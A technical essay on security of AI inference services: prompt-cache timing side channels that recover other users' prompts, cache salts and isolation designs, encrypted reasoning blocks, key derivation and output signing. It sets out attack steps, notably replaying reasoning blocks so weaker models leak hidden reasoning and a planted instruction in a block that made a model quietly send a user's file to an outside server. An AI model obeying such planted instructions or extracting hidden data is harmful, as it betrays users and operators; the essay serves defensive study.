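Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *I Know What You Asked*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, showed that an attacker can recover whole prompts. They used the order in which answers came back instead of their speed. When requests queue up, SGLang by default serves those with the longest cached match first. Suppose the attacker has recovered "Imagine you are" and wants the next word:

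1. A language model on the attacker's own computer proposes likely words, such as "a", "an" and "the".
2. The attacker sends a batch of identical dummy requests that end in an unlikely token, such as "Imagine you are %". They keep the server busy, so that later requests have to queue.
3. The attacker sends one request for each proposed word, followed by more dummies.
4. The server has now cached the dummy text, so the waiting dummies match four tokens. The correct guess also matches four, because the victim's prompt is in the cache. Wrong guesses match three, and the server leaves them until last.

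A guess that comes back among the dummies is therefore correct, and the attacker moves on to the next word. Counting partial recoveries, Wu and colleagues report success rates of 95% with no prior knowledge, 98% when the attacker knew the user's input and wanted the surrounding template, and 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the input. Without prior knowledge, they recovered the full text of 90% of 1,000 simple instructions, 78% of 153 role-playing prompts and 31% of 180 fill-in-the-blank prompts from an online marketplace.

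In one case, Wu and colleagues recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height from a fitness template with 60 requests, not counting dummy requests. Their server settings required at least 17 dummies before and 17 after each guess, so with one guess per round, the total may have exceeded 2,000. They attacked their own server, which had a single GPU. In a public cloud, the attacker's request may reach a different machine from the victim's, where the victim's prompt is not cached.

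Commercial services did share caches, however. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran tests from Stanford on 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times, then an account in a different organisation sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts. They counted a difference as caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

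Gu and colleagues found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared entries among all customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search. The chat models they tested from OpenAI and Anthropic shared entries only within an organisation, as the companies had documented. After Gu's team reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the results came out.

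A provider can pass this test and still have a cache. DeepSeek's API reported cache hits that Gu and colleagues could not detect from response times. They also failed to recover prompts word by word. One extra matching token changed the response time too little to detect reliably, and the attacker couldn't repeat a measurement because the first attempt cached the guess. Their audit shows that an outsider could confirm a guess on real services, but the evidence for recovering unknown text comes from laboratory servers.

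*KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (obormot, 2026) also describes tests on the tester's own servers. On a rented GPU running vLLM, a "victim" repeatedly sent a secret system prompt of 619 tokens, and an "attacker" sent five candidate prompts once each. The correct one took 76 milliseconds and the others 133 to 136. The candidates had to be about the same length, because a short prompt that misses the cache can finish sooner than a long one that hits it. On a laptop, the correct prompt took 45 milliseconds and the others 268 to 276. The test scripts are public, and a customer with two accounts at a provider can use them to check whether the accounts share a cache.

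These servers were nearly idle, which made the difference easy to see. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference grows with the size of the model and the length of the shared text, and shrinks on faster GPUs. Under heavy load, queueing time hides it almost completely. A busy service may therefore leak little at peak hours, but an attacker can wait for a quiet night if the cache entries last that long.

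### How a cache salt works

A cache salt is a value that the server mixes into the first hash:

h₀ = H(salt, block₀)

The later formulas stay the same. Each identifier depends on the one before it, so a different salt changes every identifier in the chain. Suppose the hospital and a clinic each send the same 48-token prompt, made up of blocks A, B and C. The identifiers below are invented and shortened.

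| Block | Either customer, no salt | Hospital, salt s₁ | Clinic, salt s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | H(A) = 4f1c | H(s₁, A) = 9a07 | H(s₂, A) = c3e2 |
| B | H(4f1c, B) = 81d0 | H(9a07, B) = 2b6e | H(c3e2, B) = f518 |
| C | H(81d0, C) = e75a | H(2b6e, C) = 60c4 | H(f518, C) = 17d9 |

Without salts, the server finds the hospital's three blocks and answers the clinic quickly. With salts, the server looks for c3e2, finds nothing and has to do the full computation, so the clinic waits whether or not the hospital has ever sent the prompt. The server then holds two identical copies of the tensors. If the clinic sends the prompt again, it gets a fast answer from its own copy, which reveals only that the clinic has sent the prompt before.

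The extra computation is negligible. Addagada measured 1.3 microseconds. The real cost is the lost reuse and the memory for duplicates.

The service must derive the salt from the caller's verified identity. If callers could choose their own, the clinic could send the hospital's salt and probe its entries. Addagada and obormot both recommend computing the salt by applying HMAC, a hash that also takes a secret key, to the tenant's identity, with the key kept on the server. The clinic then can't calculate the hospital's salt even if it knows the hospital's account number. vLLM added an optional salt after the problem was listed as CVE-2025-46570 in the public register of security flaws. According to Pennas and colleagues, vLLM still shares entries among all users by default.

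A salt only controls which requests can find a cached entry. It does not change or encrypt the tensors in the GPU's memory, so an intruder who can read that memory can read every tenant's entries.

Salts also don't protect a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. The cache compares meanings instead of hashes, so a salt doesn't stop similar questions from different tenants from matching. The operator has to keep a separate search index for each tenant.

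A company that builds an application on a shared server can get a similar effect without changing the server. NVIDIA advises putting a random session identifier in the prompt, directly after the system prompt. Sessions still share the cached system prompt, but each has its own cache for the text after the identifier. The identifier must be hard to guess, because an attacker who knows it could include it in a probe.

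### Choosing who shares a cache

Operators can give one salt to a whole organisation or a new one to every session. Options further down the table protect against more people but save less computation.

| Who shares entries | Who could test a guess | What the server must compute again |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Any customer | Nothing extra |
| Organisation | Anyone using the organisation's account | Openings that several companies use, such as public templates |
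| Workspace | Anyone using the same workspace | Also instructions that the organisation's teams have in common |
| User | Only that user | Also an application's instructions, for each user |
| Session | Only that session | Also a user's own files and instructions from earlier sessions |

Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organisation and Google's Vertex AI separates them by project. Anthropic used to separate caches by organisation and now does so by workspace.

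Researchers disagree about how much separate caches slow inference. Gu and colleagues expected per-user caches to keep much of the benefit, because different users rarely send the same long opening. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found more overlap. In one set of chat logs, users could reuse 7% from their own earlier prompts and 25% from other people's. In a set of longer conversations, the figures were 31% and 9%. Giving every user a separate cache lengthened the wait for the first token by 2–9% with Llama 2 13B and by 8–39% with the 70B version. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) put the increase at about 45% for a 14B model under moderate load.

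These figures probably overstate how much is lost by giving each organisation a separate cache. If 500 doctors use the hospital's application, reusing its 2,000 tokens of instructions counts as reuse between users, but a cache shared within the hospital still avoids reprocessing them. Separate caches prevent only the reuse of text that different organisations have in common.

Separating caches by organisation can still be too broad, though. Many applications send all their requests through one API key, so the provider treats every doctor in a hospital as the same customer. A doctor who could control enough of the prompt might check whether a colleague had submitted a particular patient's record. In a public application, strangers would share the cache. The hospital can separate users with its own session identifiers, or put applications with different users in different workspaces.

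### Sharing only part of the cache

Several research systems try to keep the savings of a shared cache while blocking attackers. They differ in how they decide what to protect.

SafeKV (Chu et al.) checks the text of cached blocks to decide which ones customers can share. It marks each new block as private, then checks it in the background with fixed patterns, a small language model and, in doubtful cases, the model that the service is running. Blocks that pass become available to everyone. In conversations with DeepSeek-R1, separate caches increased the wait for the first token by 118%, compared with 34% for SafeKV. For a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, the increases were 50% and 12%. SafeKV's throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches.

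SafeKV's protection depends on recognising sensitive text. On long prompts, where the meaning depends on context, the small model was right only about half the time, while DeepSeek-R1 was right more than 90% of the time. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt the system and found that it missed sentences such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals a diagnosis without naming it. A company's confidential instructions might also go undetected, because they need not contain personal data.

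As a backup, SafeKV monitors shared blocks for suspicious use and makes suspect ones private again. However, Chu and colleagues contradict themselves about the trigger. In one place they say the system reacts when unusually many different users request a block, and in another when a few users request it unusually often. An operator would have to settle which trigger applies before relying on this safeguard.

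CacheSolidarity (Pennas et al.) restricts sharing based on who uses each block, without examining the text. It records which user created each block. When a second user reuses a block, the system flags the last block that the two prompts have in common. After that, users can continue past the flag only into blocks they created themselves. If an attacker fills in the hospital's template with a wrong patient number, the guess matches the template and triggers the flag, so later guesses can't reach the hospital's blocks beyond it. The system allowed up to 70% more reuse than separate caches and reduced latency by up to 30%. On average, it came within 5–10% of full sharing.

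The flag doesn't stop an attacker whose first guess is correct, unless another user has already triggered it. CacheSolidarity also doesn't protect the first block of a prompt. Pennas and colleagues estimate that these gaps expose 3–4% of prompts that contain secrets, but they simulated attackers who guessed with a language model. The estimate is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who already suspects that a particular patient is being treated, because that attacker needs only one guess.

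Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, has the same weakness. It keeps one shared cache and counts how many new continuations users try after a sensitive opening. Once the count passes a limit, it delays answers until they take as long as they would without the cache. It shifts the entire answer by the same amount, because delaying only the first token would release the following ones in a burst that reveals the cache hit. The GPU still skips the cached work and can serve other requests, so throughput was up to 1.6 times that of separate caches. In tests, three published attacks did little better than random guessing against Mirage. Yan and Zhang prove that an attacker has to try many continuations to reconstruct a secret that is hard to guess, but they don't claim that Mirage hides what the first few probes reveal.

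Addagada proposes sharing the common instructions and adding the salt at the block where the customers' texts diverge. Extrapolating from other measurements, Addagada estimates that this would keep 93% of the time saved by full sharing when a prompt has 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones. However, vLLM can't yet add the salt partway through a prompt. The method also assumes the shared text is public. If it is a company's confidential system prompt, an attacker can still confirm a guess about it.

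For a hospital, a separate cache is the safer choice. Pennas and colleagues reach the same conclusion for services that need complete protection.

### Keeping the operator out

Salts protect customers from each other, but the operator usually knows them or can make the server apply them. An employee of the operator could send guessed prompts under the hospital's identity and time the answers. At most providers this would be pointless, because their software already handles the prompts unencrypted. The attack matters for services that run models in a trusted execution environment (TEE) so that even the operator can't read the prompts.

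Tinfoil is a company that runs such a service. Verma and Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Architecting secure prompt caching*, explain that a salt based on the customer's API key would not keep the company out, because it needs to know the key to bill the customer. In July 2026 Tinfoil therefore added a secret that the customer's software holds:

1. The customer's software generates a random secret, unless the customer supplies one.
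2. It encrypts the secret so that only the TEE can read it, and sends it with the request.
3. Inside the TEE, the service combines the secret with the customer's verified identity to work out which part of the cache the request may use.

An employee who sends a guess with the hospital's API key but not its secret searches a different part of the cache and finds nothing. The customer's identity is still needed, because two customers who happened to use the same secret would otherwise share entries. The secret stays the same between sessions, so a programmer's coding assistant can reuse the tensors for a long instruction file the next day.

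Every copy of the model has its own cache, so Tinfoil also had to find a way to return each request to the machine that served the previous one. The router, which also runs in a TEE, chooses the machine by combining the customer's secret with one that only Tinfoil knows. Neither the customer nor Tinfoil can work out the choice alone, which prevents a customer from directing a flood of requests at one machine.

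The protection depends on the customer sending a secret. Without one, Tinfoil falls back to a salt based on the API key, which keeps out other customers but not Tinfoil itself. The protection also depends on the TEE running the code that Tinfoil describes, so customers need to check the attestation. If the hospital keeps the secret in the same configuration file as its API key, a thief who copies the file can probe the cache as the hospital.

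### Caches on disk and on other machines

The cached tensors take up far more space than the text. Wu and colleagues give about one megabyte per token, or two gigabytes for the hospital's 2,000 tokens of instructions, though newer models need less. GPU memory also holds the weights and the requests in progress, so cached entries last only until the server needs the space. To keep them longer, providers move them to ordinary memory, to disk or to a pool that several machines share.

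Someone who steals a disk also gets any cache stored on it. Tinfoil notes in its documentation that people long assumed nobody could turn cached tensors back into text, but that research from 2025 casts doubt on this. Cached tensors on disk therefore need the same encryption as stored prompts.

Encrypting the cache is simple on one machine. The machine generates a key, keeps it in protected memory and encrypts each block before writing it to disk. If it restarts and loses the key, the files become unreadable, but it only has to compute the tensors again, so this key needs no backup, unlike the key to a model's weights or a hospital's records.

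Several machines that read the same files need the same key. An ordinary provider can use envelope encryption, with a data encryption key (DEK) for each tenant that the key management service (KMS) unwraps for every authorised server. For a service that wants to keep its own staff out, Tinfoil's documentation considers three arrangements:

- The customer sends the key with each request. Standard client software doesn't do this, so it would stop working with the service.
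- A separate service outside the TEE stores the key. Customers would then have to trust that service's code as well.
- The TEEs check each other's attestations and agree on a key among themselves. Tinfoil says that current hardware allows this but that it is complicated to build.

Tinfoil was considering the last arrangement in June 2026. When it introduced client-held secrets in July, it still kept cached prompts only in GPU memory. It mentioned ordinary memory, but not disk, as a possible next step.

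As with stored records and weight files, each encrypted block needs associated data so that nobody can swap one block for another. Here that data is the tenant, the model version and the block's identifier.

Encryption doesn't remove the need for a salt. If the identifiers are unsalted, the server will find and decrypt the hospital's blocks for anyone who sends the same text, and the fast answer will still reveal that the hospital sent it. Unsalted identifiers are even more dangerous on disk, because a thief who copies them can hash guessed prompts on their own computer and look for matches without sending the service a request or decrypting any tensors. A secret salt prevents this as long as the operator doesn't store it with the files.

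## What goes wrong when customers share a key

A cache salt keeps the clinic's requests from matching the hospital's cached prompts. Encrypted data needs a similar boundary between customers, and a provider that uses one key for everyone has to create that boundary by other means. Sharing a key creates three separate dangers:

- Theft: anyone who gets the key can read every customer's data, whichever customer's server they broke into.
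- Mix-ups: the service may accept data that it encrypted for the hospital when the clinic sends it, because the same key opens both.
- Revocation: the provider can't destroy the hospital's key without making everyone else's data unreadable.

Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. If the provider adds the customer's name as associated data, the clinic can no longer pass off the hospital's records as its own, but a thief with the key can still supply the hospital's name and read all of the hospital's records.

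### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated the break-in, reported in 2024 that the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is. The mail server checks the signature and opens that user's mailbox. The hackers had obtained a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for personal accounts, so they could forge tokens for any of those accounts. Microsoft signed tokens for companies and governments with other keys, which should have kept their mailboxes safe, but the mail server also accepted the personal-account key's signature on tokens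 for those users.

The cause was a missing check. From 2018 Microsoft published the public keys for both kinds of account in one place, so that developers could write applications for both. Its library verified the signature but left each application to check which accounts a key was allowed to sign for. When the mail team switched to the combined list in 2022, it assumed the library made that check too.

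Every forged token therefore carried a mathematically valid signature. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys after an outage linked to its manual replacement process. When the Board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

### Why providers return encrypted reasoning

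AI companies made a similar mistake about the scope of a key when they began to encrypt their models' reasoning. Before they answer, many models work through a problem in text that the customer doesn't see. Providers hide this text partly because competitors could use it to train their own models (distillation), and partly because it may contain harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer.

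The model still needs the text later. If the hospital's assistant has worked out which of two drugs a note refers to, it can answer a follow-up question better with that reasoning in its input. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends giving a model its earlier reasoning to improve results and lower costs.

Storing the reasoning between messages would cost the provider money and conflict with its promise to keep nothing for customers with zero data retention. Providers let the customer store it instead:

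1. The hospital's application sends a prompt, and the model writes its reasoning and its answer.
2. The server encrypts the reasoning and returns it as a block alongside the answer. It doesn't have to keep a copy.
3. With the next question, the application sends back the whole conversation, including the block.
4. The server checks the block's tag, decrypts the reasoning and gives it to the model.

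OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning by default to customers who have turned off storage or have zero data retention. Google's *Thought signatures* says customers must return the encrypted blocks for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic calls the encrypted field a "signature" but also describes it as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and Matthew Green found no digital signature in it.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes a block as a header, a nonce, a ciphertext and a tag. The header may name the model, the format version and the key. Unless the provider adds something more, this design does not restrict who can send the block back, in which conversation, or to which model.

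### Green's replay tests

Green tested this in May 2026, using coding agents to try many combinations. Cryptography Engineering reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted old blocks in a different account, in the wrong order and in a new conversation. OpenAI's models also accepted each other's blocks.

An accepted block might not have affected the answer, so Green looked for signs that the model had read it. In one test, a GPT-5.5 session reasoned about a social security number. Green replayed that session's block in a new session on another account, and the number appeared in the output although nobody had mentioned it there. Most replays had no visible effect, and Green couldn't reliably get a model to reveal a block's contents if the original instructions had told it not to.

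If each provider uses one global key, as Green inferred, and seldom changes it, the shared key matters most to customers with zero data retention. They store their own reasoning blocks, but anyone who stole the provider's key could read any of those blocks they obtained, whichever customer the blocks came from.

Neither company treated the report as urgent. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the results, and Green's scripts arrived too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications in the replays but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green considered that a fair decision but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other conversations and accounts.

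OpenAI had apparently enforced such a limit in some places already. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes failures in LiteLLM, a program that spreads a company's requests over several AI accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI's API rejected reasoning blocks with an error that their organisation ID did not match the target organisation. *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows the same error after a user switched from a ChatGPT login to an API key mid-conversation.

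Kankute and colleagues took this to mean that each organisation had its own key. The error message fits a single shared key at least as well. Decrypting with the wrong key only makes the tag check fail, which doesn't reveal whose block it was. A service that reports a mismatched ID has probably decrypted the block, read an ID stored in it and compared that with the caller's. Neither explanation accounts for the replays that Green saw three months later. OpenAI may have run the check only for some products or accounts, or may have dropped it.

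### What published blocks contained

In early July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues tested Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that blocks worked across conversations, accounts and, in most cases, models. Any Claude model they tested could use any other's blocks, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from all the earlier OpenAI models in the test, but the earlier models could not use blocks from GPT-5.6. The Gemini models could all use each other's blocks.

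The attack worked without a stolen key because the provider's own server decrypted any genuine block for any customer and passed the text to whichever model the request named. Cheaper models had weaker safeguards against repeating hidden reasoning, so the researchers could get a cheaper model to reveal what a stronger one had written. The Fable 5 exception blocked this attack, which shows that Anthropic already had a way to limit which models could use a block.

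Panfilov and colleagues had no original texts to check their results against, so they compared lengths. According to their online summary, they recovered 82–89% of the texts, depending on the company, to within 5% of the length the provider had reported. A close match in length doesn't prove that every word is right, but it makes wholesale invention unlikely.

They then collected 6,708 records of AI agents' work that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, and decoded 315,320 reasoning blocks from them. They reported 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys. Some of these came from test exercises with invented people and payment cards. The counts for genuine users are 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys, 30 personal email addresses, 130 names and 36 postal addresses. A language model labelled the items, so some may be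 misclassified.

Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but a session can have dozens of blocks, and 4.9% of the sessions had at least one private item. Of the 704 private items that the researchers found in the reasoning in genuine users' sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some of these may have come from the model's stored memory of earlier chats, and others may have remained in the blocks after the user deleted them from the visible text.

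Cleaning up a session was a common cause of leaks. Suppose a hospital programmer asks an agent to remove all passwords from a project before publishing it. The agent lists the passwords in its hidden reasoning so that it can find and replace them. The programmer sees no passwords in the visible files or the chat, and publishes the project with the session record. The record still contains the list, in a block that the programmer can't read.

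The same flaw allowed attacks in the other direction. Someone could publish a session with a block that contained a hidden instruction, and anyone who resumed the session would pass the instruction to their own model. In one test, a model that received such a block wrote a script to edit a slide presentation, as the user had asked. The script also sent the file to an outside server, and nothing in the visible conversation explained why.

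Panfilov and colleagues reported the problem to Microsoft, Hugging Face and the model providers before publishing in August. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working. In their summary, the researchers attribute this to stricter checks, such as including session information in the block so that it works only in the original conversation and with the model that produced it.

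As of July, no provider had published the cryptography behind its blocks. The single global key is inferred from how the services behaved, and another design could behave the same way. For example, if each customer had a separate key but the server used whichever key the block's header named, the clinic could still send the hospital's block and have the server decrypt it with the hospital's key. Separate keys prevent mix-ups only if the server chooses the key based on the caller's verified identity.

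### Tying a block to its context

The cheapest remedy keeps the shared key and adds context as associated data. For the hospital's reasoning R, the server would compute

C = Encrypt(K, N, R, "tenant: hospital; conversation: c; model: M; key version: 3")

When a block comes back, the server fills in the tenant from the login and the conversation from the messages it has just received, so another customer's block fails to decrypt. Panfilov and colleagues recommend the tenant check first, because it requires no stored data and prevents customers from using any blocks that other people have published.

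Attackers can also replay their own blocks. Someone who wants to copy a strong model's reasoning generates it in their own account, so the tenant matches. The server therefore also has to check the conversation and the model. Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain in which each block depends on the one before it. Leaving out the random values they add, the associated data for block n + 1 is

Aₙ₊₁ = H(user, session, H(Rₙ))

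where H is a hash function and Rₙ is the reasoning in block n. An attacker then needs all the preceding blocks instead of just one. A published session usually includes them all, so the chain adds little protection for published sessions without the tenant check.

Panfilov and colleagues also suggest that a server should never accept the same block twice. This would break ordinary use, since by their description customers resend every earlier block with each new message. It would also require the server to remember blocks, which providers wanted to avoid.

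None of these checks helps if someone steals the key, because associated data is not secret. A single customer also can't use the key version to revoke access. The provider can retire version 3, but that makes every customer's version 3 blocks unreadable.

#### What stricter checks cost

Anthropic introduced its checks in stages. Its *Claude Platform release notes* show that on 1 September 2026 it began tying Fable 5.1's blocks to the model and, for new accounts, to the conversation. Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September with blocks that work only in the account that produced them. Since 9 November, Fable 5.2 has checked the conversation for every account, and its blocks work only in the original account or one linked to it.

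Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documents the rules but not the cryptography. If anything before a block has changed, including the system prompt or the list of tools, the server returns an error or, if the customer prefers, leaves out the block. If the wrong account sends a block, the server leaves it out without an error, and the model answers without that reasoning. A separate help page says Anthropic checks the account to protect people whose session records leak and to stop banned distillers from using their collected blocks in new accounts.

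Customers now lose more when they switch models. If only the model that wrote a block of reasoning could read it, every switch would discard the reasoning, even from an old model to its successor. Anthropic's rule is more flexible: Fable 5.2 can read reasoning from Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but none of them can read Fable 5.2's. To enforce such a rule, a server needs a tamper-proof label that names the model that wrote the block, and a table of which models may read it. OpenAI allows reuse only within a model family. In GPT-5.6, the cheapest model can still read the strongest one's reasoning, so OpenAI has to rely more on the cheapest model's refusal to reveal it.

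The rule can also interrupt a conversation that the customer didn't choose to move to another model. If Fable 5.2 refuses a request and the service passes it to a second model, that model has to start without Fable 5.2's reasoning.

Long conversations are harder still. When a session approaches the model's limit, many applications replace the oldest messages with a summary, and every later block then fails a check on what came before it. Panfilov and colleagues suggest arranging the blocks' hashes in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. The provider could keep a few of these combined hashes to check the order of the remaining blocks after the application drops the old ones. Anthropic writes and signs the summary itself, so the reasoning in the recent messages can stay valid. Customers who instead let the server drop blocks can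 expect slower answers and considerably more output tokens.

Tying blocks to accounts causes trouble for companies that use several accounts. With LiteLLM, a conversation could start in one OpenAI organisation and continue in another that rejected its blocks. Keeping each user on one account would have solved this, but with N accounts, each user would have had only 1/N of the total capacity. Kankute and colleagues instead labelled each block with the account that produced it, so that only requests containing blocks had to return to a particular account. Those requests went there even when the account was over its rate limit.

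Anthropic has not extended the account check to its older models. Every Claude model can still read blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, and these blocks are not tied to an account. Panfilov and colleagues found that their attacks no longer worked, so other safeguards now apply, but the account check doesn't protect people who published such blocks. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire every key from before the fix. This would make the old blocks permanently unreadable, but it would also end legitimate sessions that customers had paused, so they suggest a transition period in which customers can prove that a session is theirs and have its blocks reissued. On their own, users can only delete the blocks before sharing a record and replace any password that an already published session might contain.

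### A separate key for each customer

Giving each customer a separate key limits what a thief can read. A provider with a million customers doesn't have to store a million keys, because it can calculate them from one root key:

K_t = HKDF(K_root, tenant, purpose, version)

HKDF is a standard function, which Krawczyk and Eronen specified in 2010, for turning one secret into many independent keys. If the root key is already random and each new key is 256 bits long, the calculation comes down to one keyed hash:

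K_t = HMAC-SHA256(K_root, info ‖ 1)

Here info is the tenant, purpose and version written as one string, and ‖ means joining two strings. The same inputs always give the same key, so a server can recompute it whenever the hospital sends a request. Someone who steals the hospital's key can't use it to compute the root key or the clinic's key.

The string needs clear boundaries between its parts. If the server joins the numbers without a separator, tenant 1 with version 23 and tenant 12 with version 3 both give "123" and therefore the same key. Prefixing each part with its length prevents this.

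Giving each key a purpose separates the uses of one customer's data. The hospital's key for reasoning blocks can't open its logs, and a program that handles only reasoning never needs the log key. Microsoft's mail server could have refused the personal-account key if it had always checked a key's purpose.

Separate keys also help a provider stay within NIST's limit of 2^32 encryptions per key when nonces are random. Green noted that the 12-byte nonces in Anthropic's blocks were probably a little too short. A provider that issued a billion blocks a day under one key would reach the limit in just over four days, while a customer with its own key and a million blocks a day would take nearly 12 years.

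Even if each customer's key is derived from a root key, anyone who obtains the root key can calculate all the others. The provider should therefore keep the root key in a KMS or hardware security module and give each server only the keys of the customers it is currently serving.

They also don't give a customer real revocation. The provider can erase the hospital's key from every server, but anyone with the root key can calculate it again from the hospital's name. To change this, the provider can add a random secret s_t for each customer and store it separately:

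K_t = HKDF(K_root, s_t, tenant, purpose, version)

Destroying the hospital's s_t makes its data unreadable without affecting the clinic's, as long as no copy of s_t remains in a backup. But the provider then has to protect and back up a million small secrets, which derivation was meant to avoid. It could instead create a random KEK for each customer in a KMS, but it would then have more keys to manage and pay for.

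### Keeping the reasoning on the server

A provider can also store the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer only a random identifier, so a published session record contains nothing to decrypt. OpenAI offers this to customers who let it store responses. In November 2026, Anthropic launched a trial of message threads, which keep a whole conversation on its servers. Threads expire five minutes after the last request and disappear within an hour of their last use.

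The server must check that the identifier belongs to the caller. Without this check, the clinic can continue the hospital's conversation, which is the same mix-up even though no cryptography is involved. The provider can delete one customer's reasoning without affecting anyone else's, although it must handle copies in backups separately. However, it has to run a large database and can no longer promise to store nothing. A short expiry time limits what a thief could find, but a doctor who returns after lunch may be unable to continue the stored conversation.

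A provider could avoid the problem by deleting the reasoning after each answer, an option that some Qwen models support. There would then be no block to protect or revoke, but the model would lose the record of why it made its earlier decisions. In March 2026, a caching change that Anthropic intended to improve efficiency dropped earlier reasoning from conversations, and the company later described this as a fault in its coding product.

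| Arrangement | Someone steals a key | The clinic sends the hospital's block | Only the hospital wants its data made unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | Exposes every customer | Server accepts it | Impossible |
| Shared key with context as associated data | Exposes every customer | Server rejects it | Impossible |
| Derived key for each customer | Exposes one customer, or all if it is the root key | Server rejects it if it chooses the key by caller | Provider can stop deriving the key, but the root key can recreate it |
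| Derived key with a stored secret for each customer | Exposes one customer, or all if the thief takes the root key and every secret | Server rejects it if it chooses the key by caller | Provider destroys the hospital's secret |
| Reasoning stored on the server | Depends on the database's keys, and the thief also needs the database | Server rejects the identifier if it checks the owner | Provider deletes the hospital's records |

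The best design for reasoning blocks encrypts them with a key derived for each customer and includes the conversation and model as associated data. Separate keys limit the damage if one is stolen and prevent one customer from using another's blocks. The associated data prevents customers from reusing their own blocks in a different conversation or with a different model.

Some leaks remain under every arrangement that returns reasoning to a model. The model has to read the text, so a customer may still persuade it to reveal some. The length of a block also shows roughly how much the model wrote. Green asked a model to do a long calculation if a secret bit was 1 and a short one if it was 0, then inferred the bit from the length of the block or the time the answer took.

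### The service that may use every key

Separate keys protect customers from each other only if no single account can use them all. Suppose a provider creates a KEK for each of its 10,000 customers and lets its logging service use every one, because the service writes everybody's logs. An intruder who takes over that service can ask the KMS to decrypt each customer's DEKs, so the 10,000 keys protect the data from that intruder about as well as one shared key would.

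Amazon's KMS supports associated data, which it calls the encryption context, as a set of labels such as "tenant = hospital". The labels also appear in the audit log, so they are good evidence of whose data a server opened, but they should not include patients' names.

Like other associated data, the labels work well against mistakes, such as a bug that fetches the hospital's record for the clinic, but they do little against the intruder, who controls the service and can supply any label.

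To stop the intruder, the provider has to take the permission away from the service and attach it to the request:

1. The hospital logs in, and a small identity service verifies the login.
2. The identity service issues credentials that last a few minutes and carry the tag "hospital".
3. The logging service uses these credentials to call the KMS.
4. The key policy allows the call only if the tag on the credentials matches the label in the encryption context.

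The logging service has no standing permission to open customer data, so an intruder there can open only the data of customers whose requests arrive during the break-in. The identity service becomes the most valuable target, but it is much smaller than a logging or inference service, and the provider can watch it more closely.

Background jobs, such as building a search index or scanning old logs for abuse, don't fit this scheme easily. They run when no customer is logged in, so they need permission from somewhere else. The provider can give a job access to one customer's data at a time and raise an alarm if it opens data from far more customers in an hour than normal.

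With customer-managed keys, each customer's KMS can also reject requests to use the key. Someone who took over the single Amazon identity that OpenAI uses for all these customers could send requests to every customer's KMS, but each customer could see the requests in its own log and cut off access without waiting for OpenAI.

### Why provider-owned keys are the usual default

Despite this advantage, most customers are probably better off with keys that the provider owns. A small clinic may have nobody who knows how to run a KMS, and one mistake could stop the service or destroy the clinic's data. Provider-owned keys need no setup, and the provider can replace them without asking customers to act.

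A clinic can't revoke a provider-owned key or see who used it, so a hospital with its own security team may have good reason to choose a customer-managed key. But the other two dangers don't depend on who owns the key. A provider can derive a separate key for each customer and add the customer's identity as associated data without the customer noticing. Customers who never change a setting need this most, so providers should do it by default instead of selling it as an upgrade.

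A customer with two unlinked accounts can check part of this from outside by sending a block from one to the other, as Green did, and seeing whether the service refuses or ignores it. The test can't distinguish separate keys from one shared key with a label, because the service refuses the block in both cases. The customer has to ask the provider how much a thief could read with one stolen key.

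## Signing what a model produces

Suppose the hospital's assistant tells a doctor to give a patient 20 mg of a drug, and a lawyer later asks what the assistant wrote. The hospital and the AI company each have a record of the exchange, and either could have edited its own copy. If the company had signed the answer when it sent it, a court could check the signature without trusting either side.

### Who can check the proof

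Anyone who can check an HMAC tag could also have made it, so a tag would not convince a court, but it is enough for software that checks its own records. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes software that runs an AI agent's tools, such as an email search, makes a tagged record of each call, and checks those records itself. The language model never sees the key, so it can't forge a record of a search that never happened.

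A court needs a digital signature, which anyone can check with the company's public key. The "signature" field in Claude's reasoning blocks can't serve this purpose, because it holds encrypted text that only Anthropic can open. Most of the designs below use Ed25519, which has 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures.

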